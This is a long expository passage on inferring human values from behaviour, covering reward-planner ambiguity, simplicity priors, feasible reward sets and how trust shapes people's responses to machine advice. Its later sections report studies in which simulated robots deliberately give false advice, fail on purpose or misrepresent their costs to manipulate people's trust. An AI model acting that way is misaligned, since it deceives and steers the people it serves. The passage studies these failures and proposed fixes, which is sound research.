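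Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose the machine considers two planners, one that picks the better option and one that picks the worse, and two reward functions, one that favours smoking and one that favours quitting. All four combinations start out equally probable. The person smokes, which leaves only a maximiser who wants to smoke and a minimiser who wants to quit, each with a probability of 0.5. Seeing the person smoke again will not change those probabilities. If the machine had started by giving maximisers a probability of 0.9, it would now be 90 per cent sure that the person wants to smoke, and would remain so however long it watched, because that figure comes entirely from the probabilities it first assigned to the planners.

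In general, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. It has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the problem in terms of information: the planner and the reward function together contain more of it than the policy does. The same paper holds that the reward function follows once the planner and the policy are known, which is why Shah and colleagues learn the planner first. Even this needs a qualification, because an indifferent planner would produce the same policy for any reward function.

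A machine that influences people can make their preferences harder to infer by creating misleading evidence. Suppose it shows somebody a manipulative advertisement and the person buys the product. Under one pair, the person is rational and wants the product whenever they have seen the advertisement. Under another, their wants never changed and the advertisement overrode their judgement. Both predict the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own policy serves that reward function badly. The definition is reasonable, but the machine can apply it only after choosing between the two pairs.

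### The cost of not knowing

A machine that has to act without knowing the reward function may have a large regret, which is the reward it fails to earn for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for machines that receive corrupted reward signals. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward function.

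With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from choosing an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A machine that always buys cigarettes for its owner risks that regret if the owner wants to quit, and one that always throws them away risks it if the owner wants to smoke. A machine that decides by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 0, so its average regret is 1 in either case, which is half the maximum and the lowest regret it can guarantee.

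The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a machine with only behaviour to learn from has no guarantee of doing better than this, but it does not predict that a machine will do this badly with real people.

### Whether simple explanations are better

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and they usually pick the simplest. One might expect the same preference, known as Occam's razor, to rule out contrived planners. A referee who reviewed Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, thought that the no-free-lunch theorem (that no method can work without assumptions) added little to what Everitt and colleagues had shown, and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution.

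Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A program can produce a person's policy by running a planner on a reward function, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the person's behaviour. A program that has the policy needs only a few more symbols to produce a degenerate pair. It can add a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero, or a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest reward. These degenerate pairs are therefore all close in complexity to the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

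Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not even distinguish a reward function R from its negative, −R. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p combined with −R produces the same policy as p combined with R. In a programming language, "choose the highest" is about as long as "choose the lowest", and changing the sign of every reward adds almost nothing to the program's length. So the explanation that a person seeks pleasure and makes small mistakes is about as simple as the explanation that they seek pain and are very bad at getting it.

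Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any language in which the operations are short. They also claim that the pair most of us would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but they support this with arguments and a conjecture rather than a proof. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this error for each product and each person. The degenerate pairs don't need such details, because they imply that the person is always wrong or never wrong. As an invented example, suppose a degenerate pair takes 50 bits more than the policy and a description of human errors takes 10,000. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so the reasonable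 pair would have a negligible probability.

This argument has a gap, because a reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If the brain contains something like a set of wants and an error-prone method of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour may contain both. The degenerate pairs would have to include that whole program, plus a few extra symbols. The NIPS referee had a similar doubt about the submitted version, which assumed without much justification that information about errors is complex even for someone who knows the policy. The referee also asked how large the "small" differences in length could be, which matters because a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. After reading the reply, the referee found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

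The better support for the conjecture is that people disagree about which behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two groups divide the same behaviour differently into wants and mistakes, the simplest division can match at most one group's.

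Other measures of simplicity would not obviously help either. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character, but the designer would have to know that pair already. One could also penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The greedy pair looks slow because it consults the policy once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed it up, and the indifferent pair already runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity would not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations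 and the greedy pair in the rest.

The same problem arises for Occam's razor in physics, where contrived laws can also reproduce every observation. It matters less there because physicists mostly want to predict what will happen, and equivalent theories give the same predictions. The fitting pairs also predict the same behaviour, but they imply different answers about what a helper should do, and a machine that infers rewards needs that answer.

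### Assumptions about what counts as an error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation cannot supply them. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

People make such judgements every day when they decide that a friend has made a mistake, and others often agree with them. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. This is encouraging because it means that suitable assumptions exist and a machine might be given them. However, the machine would have to learn them from human judgements as well as from the behaviour being judged. Those judgements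 will also give no clear answer where people disagree, as many do about whether a contented smoker is making a mistake.

When people are asked what they want, their answers are also behaviour. A smoker may tell their doctor that they want to quit because it is the expected thing to say. Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers who want to quit say so to their doctor, and so do 30 per cent of those who don't. The statement then triples the odds that the smoker wants to quit. This calculation depends on the two percentages, which nobody can measure without some other way of knowing who wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Still, the assumption that people usually mean what they say is far weaker than a complete theory of their errors. A commenter on one of Armstrong's online posts suggested that a good way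 of eliciting preferences might leave fewer assumptions to make.

It may also help to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, whose opponent has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand, and want him to win a lot of money. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and her action fits both. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from her opponent's behaviour. But we would have to trust that the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no labels. Somebody would have to decide which brain activity represents a want and which represents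 a belief.

The methods of Shah and colleagues also rely on normative assumptions. One is that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the anti-greedy pair. The inferred rewards earned 86 per cent of the maximum with this assumption and 2.6 per cent without it. Like noisy rationality, it still leads to the wrong conclusion about the smoker who wants to quit. Another assumption is that the rewards for some tasks are known, which is safer if an experimenter has set them. Otherwise somebody has to declare what the person wanted in the training examples, and the network will learn to treat every departure from that declaration as an error. Because the methods also assume that people plan in the same way across tasks, the network will then attribute the same errors to them in new cases. Shah and colleagues call this last assumption strong and expect people to have different biases in different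 tasks.

Researchers who learn the planner from data don't need a formula for each bias in advance. They still need to know what the person wanted in some cases, or roughly how well the person chooses.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

Some researchers avoid modelling the planner. They collect every reward function compatible with what people did, known as the feasible reward set, and use further evidence to narrow it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that adding demonstrations from flawed experts can make the set much smaller, but still required one optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

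In its place they use a declared limit, ε, on how far each person's total reward falls short of the best possible. A reward function r stays in the set if, for every person k,

(best possible reward under r) − (person k's reward under r) ≤ εₖ

This doesn't specify how people err, so they can be impatient, ignorant or careless in any pattern. Each new person adds a condition, which can only remove reward functions from the set.

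The declared limit on the person's shortfall, ε, now takes the place of a model of the planner. Suppose the rewards for smoking and not smoking add up to 1, and the reward for smoking is s. A person who always smokes falls short of the best available reward by 1 − 2s if s is below 0.5, and by 0 otherwise. The feasible values of s therefore run from 0.5 to 1 when ε is 0, and from 0.4 to 1 when ε is 0.2. If the person really wants to quit and s is 0.2, the shortfall is 0.6, so both limits exclude the true value. Raising ε to 0.6 makes the true value feasible, but the range then runs from 0.2 to 1, which also includes a strong preference for smoking.

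Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues state that their results hold only if the declared limits do not exclude any reward function they hope to recover. They acknowledge that nobody may know the right limits in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

The set also always contains a reward function that gives everything the same value, like the indifferent pair's zero reward. To avoid choosing it, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues pick the reward function in the set under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. This rule is sensible for people who are mostly competent. For the smoker, with a coin toss as the baseline, it selects s = 1.

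The method works best when people make different mistakes. In one experiment, simulated people crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each person knew only one shortcut, so all of them were far from optimal, but together they knew all 20. With data from one person, truly optimal behaviour fell short by 0.389 when judged by the inferred reward function. With data from twenty people, the shortfall was only 0.043. A maximum-entropy method, which assumes noisy rationality, barely reduced the shortfall, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it learns from how often people do things and most people took longer routes.

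A test with a small language model had the same design. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the other four. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

In both experiments, at least one demonstrator always knew what the others did not. The theory also requires this, unless some mixture of the demonstrators already comes close to optimal behaviour. Ignorance of shortcuts varies between people, but nearly everyone shares many of the biases that psychologists study. If every demonstrator gives in to the same temptation, adding more demonstrators provides no evidence that it was a temptation rather than a true preference.

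## The case for modelling distrust of the machine

In most of the methods so far, the machine only observes. Once it gives advice, it influences the behaviour it is trying to learn from. Anna, who distrusts the app because it once sent her to a locked door, might reject its advice and go to café B even though she wanted A. Trust can also mislead an observer, because if she goes where the app suggests, she may like the café or may just be following the advice. A machine that models only her preferences will mistake the effects of trust or distrust for a preference.

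To separate the two, the machine needs a trust-behaviour model, a rule for how a person's trust in the machine affects their response to its advice. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two such rules. Both represent trust as a number t between 0 and 1, and in the paper's simulations the person follows the advice with probability t. Otherwise, the person ignores the advice and decides alone under the disuse model, or does the opposite of what the machine advises under the reverse-psychology model.

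Suppose Anna prefers A, distrusts the app, and the app recommends A. If she follows the disuse model, she will probably go to A because she already prefers it. If she follows the reverse-psychology model, she will probably go to B. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research in which people did the opposite of what other people told them, but had no comparable evidence about machines. Most earlier work on robots assumed disuse.

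### What an acceptance reveals

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, combined the disuse model with noisy rationality. A person who ignores the advice chooses by the softmax. If p is the probability that this person would choose the recommended action unaided, then

P(accept) = t + (1 − t)p

P(refuse) = (1 − t)(1 − p)

The formula for accepting advice has two terms because the person may follow the advice out of trust, or may ignore it and happen to choose the same thing.

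In their task, a soldier searches a row of buildings for gunmen. Before each one, a machine recommends either bringing up an armoured robot for protection, which takes time, or going straight in. In their simulations, meeting a gunman without protection costs 10 units of health and using the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. The soldier gives health a weight w and time a weight 1 − w. The machine infers w by Bayes' rule:

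P(w | response) ∝ P(response | w, t) P(w)

The following example uses these formulas and costs but does not come from the paper. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a gunman in the next building, β is 1, and the machine assigns equal probability to health weights of 0.9 and 0.2. With a weight of 0.9, using the armoured robot costs 1 and going without it costs 4.5 on average, so a soldier deciding alone would use it with probability 0.97. With a weight of 0.2, the costs are 8 and 1, and the probability is 0.0009. The machine recommends the armoured robot, and the soldier uses it.

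| Trust the machine assumes | P(accept) if w = 0.9 | P(accept) if w = 0.2 | Probability that w = 0.9 after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.53 |
| t = 0.1 | 0.974 | 0.101 | 0.91 |
| t = 0 (trust ignored) | 0.971 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A very trusting soldier would probably have accepted the advice whether or not they cared about health, so the machine learns almost nothing from the acceptance. If a distrustful soldier accepts, that is good evidence that they care about health. A machine that ignores trust in effect sets t to 0, as if the soldier had never heard the advice, and becomes nearly certain of the soldier's preferences after one building.

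More data would not reduce that certainty. If the soldier's health weight is really 0.2 and trust stays at 0.9, the soldier accepts the advice nine times in ten. A machine that ignores trust treats each acceptance as evidence of about 1,000 to 1 for the wrong weight and each refusal as evidence of only 34 to 1 against it, so over many buildings it grows more confident in its mistake. This is the same error as with the smoker who wants to quit, except that here the machine's own advice causes the behaviour that misleads it.

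If the machine does not know how much the soldier trusts it, each response is also evidence about trust. Suppose trust levels of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely and independent of the health weight. An acceptance raises the probability of high trust from 0.5 to 0.64 and the probability of the high health weight to 0.66. It is mainly evidence against the soldier being distrustful and also wanting to save time. A refusal is more informative, and makes the machine 90 per cent sure that trust is low and 97 per cent sure that the health weight is 0.2.

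### What a refusal reveals

When the machine knows t, the comparison between the two weights after a refusal is

P(refuse | w = 0.9) / P(refuse | w = 0.2) = (1 − t)(0.029) / ((1 − t)(0.999)) = 0.029

The factor (1 − t) cancels, so a refusal lowers the probability of the high health weight from 0.5 to 0.03 at every level of trust below 1. Under the disuse model, people refuse advice only when they are deciding for themselves, so a refusal always expresses a preference. One refusal from a soldier with trust of 0.9 provides about as much evidence as 34 acceptances. A machine can therefore learn a trusting person's preferences, but slowly, and mostly from that person's rare refusals.

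This reasoning fails if the soldier is contrary. Under the reverse-psychology model, the soldier refuses with probability 1 − t, whatever they want. The factor (1 − t) still cancels when the machine knows t, but no other factor remains, so the machine learns nothing about the health weight from the refusal.

A machine that wrongly assumed disuse would draw confident conclusions from such refusals. Suppose a soldier does the opposite of whatever the machine recommends, regardless of his own wishes. The machine recommends the armoured robot, and he goes in without it. The machine then calculates a 97 per cent probability that he wants to save time, so at the next building it recommends going straight in. He sends for the armoured robot, and the machine calculates a 97 per cent probability that he wants to protect his health.

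### How trust changes

The cancellation also fails if trust itself depends on what the person wants, which is likely because people judge advice by how well it served them. Write S for a person's accumulated good experience of the machine and F for the bad. In the model that both research groups use, trust varies randomly around an average of

S / (S + F)

Each success adds a fixed amount to S and each failure adds a fixed amount to F. Guo and colleagues add 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, because failures affect people's trust more. If S starts at 100 and F at 50, average trust is 0.67. One success raises it to 0.69 and one failure lowers it to 0.59. Each event changes trust less as experience builds up. With these settings, average trust in a machine that succeeds two times in three would eventually be only 0.5.

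Bhat and colleagues count a recommendation as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own reward function. Suppose the machine recommends the armoured robot and there is a gunman in the building. A soldier with a health weight of 0.9 has given up 1 to avoid losing 9 and counts a success, while a soldier with a weight of 0.2 has given up 8 to avoid losing 2 and counts a failure. If this moves the first soldier's trust from 0.5 to 0.67 and the second's to 0.33, a refusal at the next building favours the low health weight by 68 to 1 instead of 34 to 1, because t now differs between the two hypotheses and the factor (1 − t) no longer cancels.

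The update that Bhat and colleagues use leaves this evidence out by putting the same value of t into the formula for every candidate weight. In their experiments, people reported their trust after each building, so the machine had a direct reading of t. But a drop in trust after a correct warning is itself a sign that the person minds the delay.

People also judge advice by what happened rather than by what was likely to happen. Suppose gunmen are present in only 30 per cent of buildings. For a soldier with a health weight of 0.9, using the armoured robot still means a loss of 1, against an average loss of 2.7 without it, so the machine should recommend it every time. But 70 per cent of the buildings turn out to be empty, and in those the soldier feels that the machine wasted his time. Bhat and colleagues found this effect in their simulations. When the soldier and the machine were both extremely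 averse to risk, trust was generally very low even though their values matched. In other cases, a mismatch between their values damaged trust badly only when threats were common.

Low trust is therefore an unreliable sign that the machine has misjudged what someone wants, since trust may be low only because good advice happened to lead to bad outcomes.

### Whether trust helps to predict what people do

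In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model with trust predicts people better than one without it. They showed people videos of a robot arm clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in. Stepping in earned no points. If the robot succeeded, the team earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If it dropped the object, the team lost nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. People rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale after each object.

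In their model, unlike in the disuse model, trust determines the person's belief b that the robot will succeed, and the person then chooses by the softmax with β = 1. For the wine glass, letting the robot continue is worth 3b − 9(1 − b). At b = 0.9 this is 1.8, and the person lets the robot continue with probability 0.86. At b = 0.6 it is −1.8, and the probability is 0.14. The person loses nothing if the robot fails with a bottle, so trust matters much less there.

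Chen and colleagues fitted this model to data from 222 people and compared it with a model in which beliefs about the robot never changed. The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero for a better fit, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without, so the data are about 21 times as probable under the trust model. This gain is small given that the trust model uses two parameters for each kind of object and the simpler model uses one. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for additional parameters, subtracts one point of log-likelihood for each, which would cancel nearly all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues report no such correction. They attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between people.

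The trust model was more useful for planning. In an online experiment with 201 people, a robot that planned with it took the bottles first and left the wine glass until people trusted it more. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass, which was worth most. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher (p = 0.006), and people stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can. In another test, with a real robot arm and 20 people, people stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass and never for the can.

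The robot always succeeded in these tests, so people lost points whenever they stopped it out of distrust. But average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on building trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that a success affects trust more when it comes early, so a robot that picked up the glass first gained more trust when people let it do so. An engineer with no model of trust could also have told the robot to start with the unbreakable objects, but the experiment did not include such a robot.

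Chen and colleagues told people the rewards, but a robot that had to infer them would struggle to tell whether someone who steps in values the wine glass highly or doubts the robot's grip. Anna's case raised the same difficulty of separating wants from beliefs, since she might have thought café A was shut, but here the belief is about the robot itself.

### Whether learning a person's values earns trust

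The experiments with the armoured robot did require the machine to infer what people wanted. Each participant completed missions with three machines. The first kept a fixed health weight and assumed the person shared it. The second inferred the person's weight and used it to predict their trust and choices, but based its advice on its own weight. The third inferred the person's weight and adopted it.

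Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried this with 12 engineering students. People put the most trust in the machine that adopted their weights, which scored higher on a standard trust questionnaire than the machine that learned nothing (p = 0.001) and the one that kept its own weights (p = 0.014). The same researchers describe two larger experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). In one, with 24 people, the machine began by treating every health weight as equally likely. The 2024 paper reports the same 24 people, and the earlier 12 may be among them, since data collection was still going on. In the other experiment, with 30 people, the machine began with a good estimate based on earlier participants.

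| | Fixed weight | Learns, keeps own weight | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No initial estimate (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| **Good initial estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
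| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

Performance combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the preference each person stated beforehand. It did not differ significantly in either experiment. Trust and the number of recommendations followed differed significantly only when the machine started without an estimate.

The size of the gain in trust depends on how poor the alternatives were. Without an initial estimate, the machines that didn't adapt gave health and time equal weight. With the penalties used in the simulations, equal weights never favour using the armoured robot, because using it always incurs a penalty of 5 and going without it incurs at most 5. Most people in this task care more about health than time, so the machines with fixed weights tended to recommend risks that most participants didn't want to take, and people distrusted them for it.

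When the machine started with a good estimate, adapting to each individual did not increase trust. People said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive machine than on the fixed one (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive machine's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

It is less surprising that performance stayed the same given that the screen showed the drone's estimate of the danger, so people could decide sensibly without the machine's advice. Bhat and colleagues conclude that, when the machine lacks a good initial estimate of people's preferences, adapting to them builds trust and does not harm the team's results. The experiments support this conclusion, but they do not show that modelling trust improves the inference of what people want. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare the health weights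 their machine inferred with those inferred by a machine that learned from people's responses as if trust played no part.

### A machine that gains from distrust

A machine that can predict how its actions affect trust can also choose actions in order to change trust. This is the main objection to modelling trust, and Guo and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simulation. At each of 15 sites, their robot scans for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Its only goals are the ones it shares with the person, which are to protect the person's health and avoid wasting time.

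If the person follows the reverse-psychology model and trust is 0.2, advising against the gear gives an 80 per cent chance that the person wears it. This works as well as honest advice when trust is 0.8. The robot has least influence at 0.5, where the person is equally likely to wear the gear or not whatever the robot says, so it gains influence by moving trust in either direction. Lowering trust is faster because failures count double. With S and F both at 100, a success raises trust from 0.5 to 0.52, while a failure lowers it to 0.45. At neutral trust, the robot therefore deliberately gave bad advice so that the person would distrust it enough to be steered.

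The table shows average scores over 10,000 simulated missions in which trust began at 0.33 and the robot's scanner was accurate. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's reward, and what it assumes a distrustful person does | Score if the person does the opposite | Score if the person ignores advice | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, assumes the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task only, assumes ignoring | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
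| Task plus trust bonus, assumes the opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |

Manipulation helped if the person really was contrary. If the person merely ignored distrusted advice, the robot that expected contrariness scored 98 points lower than a robot with the right model and also lost the person's trust. The machine's assumption about distrust therefore matters a good deal, although in practice nobody may know which model fits a given person.

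When the robot assumed disuse, meaning that a person who distrusts it will ignore it, it did not manipulate. It gains nothing from a person who ignores it, so it tries to win the person's trust. In their paper on the 12 engineering students, Bhat and colleagues therefore argue that their combined model removes the problem of manipulation as long as the robot and the person have the same values.

Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that this is too optimistic. In a further simulation, their robot had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the wine glass and could fail on purpose with any object. It began by reaching for the can. If the person stepped in, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went on to the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person trust it less and step in when it reached for the glass. Although the simulated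 person was not contrary and shared the robot's reward function, fooling the person gave a better average score (−1.36) than trying to be trusted as much as possible (−1.65).

The robot got the person to step in by giving a false impression of how well it handles bottles. One could defend this, since the robot really was likely to break the glass and the person was right to intervene. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm cannot speak. A robot that could say "I will probably drop this" would have had less reason to fail on purpose.

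A machine rewarded for learning what someone wants might also have an incentive to be distrusted. In the armoured-robot example, a soldier with a health weight of 0.2 who ignores all advice reveals that weight almost completely at the first building. If the soldier's trust were 0.9, the machine would need about 16 buildings on average to become 95 per cent sure of the weight. Nobody appears to have programmed a machine to lower trust for this reason, but the incentive follows from the acceptance formula.

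### Rewarding the machine for being trusted

Guo and colleagues proposed correcting the manipulation by giving the robot a bonus whenever its advice matched the danger. The bonus is worth 30 points at the first site and shrinks almost to nothing by the fifteenth, so that the robot builds trust early and then concentrates on the task. When trust began at 0.67, the bonus barely lowered the score with a contrary person, from −798 to −801, and final trust rose from 0.60 to 0.63. When trust began at 0.33, the bonus lowered the score with a contrary person from −768 to −833. At the last site, where trust could bring no later benefit, the robot still gave false advice to people who distrusted it.

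The size of this bonus was a guess. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, worked out how to limit its cost in advance. They give every state of trust a number Φ, called its potential, and pay the robot

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

after each site. This has the same form as the terms that could be added to Anna's rewards without changing her route, where her gain on reaching the street corner cancelled her loss on leaving it. Over a mission of N sites, nearly all the payments cancel in the same way. Only γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) remains, and the robot can influence only the final state. The designer chooses the largest loss in task reward that is acceptable, ε, and scales Φ so that γᴺΦ(final state) can vary by no more than ε. The robot then never gives up more than ε of the task reward for the sake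 of trust.

In simulations with a contrary person, an ε of 30 made the robot's first advice honest over a somewhat wider range of trust levels, and an ε of 300 made it honest over most of them. Meeting a threat without protective gear carries a penalty of 110 in this task, so an honest robot may have to be allowed a loss almost as large as the penalty for three such encounters. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. If the person follows some other rule, the actual loss may be larger.

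Rewarding a robot for trust differs from rewarding it for honesty. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) showed this with a simulated card game in which a player lays cards face down and may lie about them. The robot knows whether the player is lying and advises a simulated partner whether to challenge. The partner tends to do the opposite of the advice when its trust in the robot is low. After training on 8,000 recorded games, a robot rewarded only for its team's results learned to give false advice to partners who distrusted it.

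The partner can catch the robot giving false advice only when the cards are turned over. If the opponent is lying and the robot says "don't challenge", a partner who does the opposite will challenge, see the cards and catch the robot. If the opponent is honest and the robot says "challenge", the same partner doesn't challenge and never finds out. The robot rewarded only for results used the first trick successfully 3,484 times and the second 454 times. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for trust that applied only when trust was below 0.5, successful uses of the first trick fell to 192 and those of the second rose to 1,468.

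Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. The robot deceived its partner less often in total, but the partner could not detect most of the deception that remained. When trust was low, the partner also made the right decision only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent with the robot rewarded only for results and 53 per cent with one that gave random advice.

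No one has tried these remedies on people who know that a machine is managing their trust. Such people might reasonably trust the machine less, regardless of how well it has performed.

### When distrust is reasonable

A person who discounts a machine's advice may be right to do so, although the models so far treat distrust as an obstacle to good advice or accurate inference. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, analysed a case in which the robot's goals differ from the person's. The person has to infer the robot's reward function from its behaviour, which reverses the usual roles.

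A person and a robot are setting a table. Both want more plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. On each of two turns, only one of them can carry plates, and no more than two. Each plate on the table at the end adds 1 to each one's reward. Carrying n plates on a turn subtracts 0.2n² from the robot's reward or 0.25n² from the person's, depending on who carries them. The person does not know that the robot's coefficient is 0.2 and at first considers all values from 0 to 1.5 equally likely.

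If the person knew the robot's cost, the robot would bring two plates on each turn, for a reward of 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4, and the person's reward would be 4. But the robot can bring one plate on the first turn instead. A robot that was not trying to mislead the person would do that only if its cost were between 1/3 and 1. A trusting person therefore estimates the cost at 2/3 on average, concludes that carrying is hard for the robot, and brings two plates on the next turn. The robot ends up with 2.8, a gain of 0.4, and the person with 2, a loss of 2.

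The person's only mistake was to assume that the robot chose its actions only for their direct results, and not for what the person would infer from them. A warier person knows that a strategic robot would bring one plate whenever its cost is between 1/7 and 1, and so estimates the average cost at 4/7, which is still high enough for the trick to work. The outcomes differ if both people start with good reason to think that the robot's cost is low. The trusting person raises the estimate to 0.43 and carries the plates. The wary person cannot be fooled, so the robot brings all four plates itself, and the person receives 4 instead of 2.

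Losey and Sadigh do not think that such behaviour is always bad. A robot that helps a patient recover might be right to get the patient to carry some plates. In their user study, people became more involved when the robot planned this way. Whether this helps the patient or imposes on them depends on what they want, and the model assumes that the robot already has this information.

Similar reasoning applies when a machine says how confident it is. Suppose its advice is right 60 per cent of the time, and it benefits whenever someone takes the advice. If it says "I'm certain" whenever it is right and never when it is wrong, people should believe it. If it also says so in half of the cases where it is wrong, "certain" means a 75 per cent chance of being right. If it always says so, the word gives no information and people should go back to 60 per cent. A person who hears "certain" and acts as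 though the chance were 75 per cent may look distrustful, but has learned how often the machine says it when it is wrong.

A machine that overlooks a person's distrust will misread their preferences. Suppose the machine in the soldier's task announces a 90 per cent chance of a gunman in buildings where the real figure is 50 per cent. The soldier has noticed the exaggeration and takes the risk to be 50 per cent. With a health weight of 0.6, he faces a penalty of 4 if he uses the armoured robot and an average of 3 if he doesn't, so he goes in alone. The machine assumes he believes its warning. Leaving random mistakes aside, it infers that his health weight must be below 0.53, because he refused protection at a 90 per cent risk. At a building with a true risk of 80 per cent, it will then advise him to go straight in, although he would want the armoured robot.

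## What is lost when a biased person is treated as merely noisy

The machine misreads the wary soldier because it has the wrong model of how he decides. A machine that treats every departure from the best choice as a random slip also has the wrong model of anyone whose errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measures how much this worsens the machine's inferences about what people want, and how well a machine could do if its model of the person's errors were exactly right. It uses only simulated people, because experimenters cannot give a volunteer one bias and remove the rest, and have no independent record of what the volunteer wanted.

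### Changing one part of the calculation

A perfect planner can find the value of every state by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update. It starts with a value of 0 everywhere, then recomputes each value from those of the states that might come next:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ T(s,a,s′) (r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

Here r(s,a,s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a. After enough rounds, the values stop changing, and the planner takes the action with the highest total in each state. Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing only one part of this update.

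| Part of the update | Alteration | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Makes random errors |
| Transition chances | More extreme or more even odds | Overestimates or underestimates their control |
| Transition chances | Higher odds for good or for bad outcomes | Is an optimist or a pessimist |
| Reward | Logarithm of gains and losses, with a separate weight on losses | Has a bias from prospect theory |
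| Sum of present reward and later value | Partly the larger of the two | Cares most about the most intense moment |
| Discount | Lower γ, fewer rounds, or hyperbolic discounting | Is short-sighted or impatient |

The simplest change is to stop value iteration early. After h rounds, the values include only rewards within h steps, so the person plans as though there were no later rewards.

An optimist runs all the rounds but with the wrong odds:

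T′(s,a,s′) ∝ T(s,a,s′) exp(ω(r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)))

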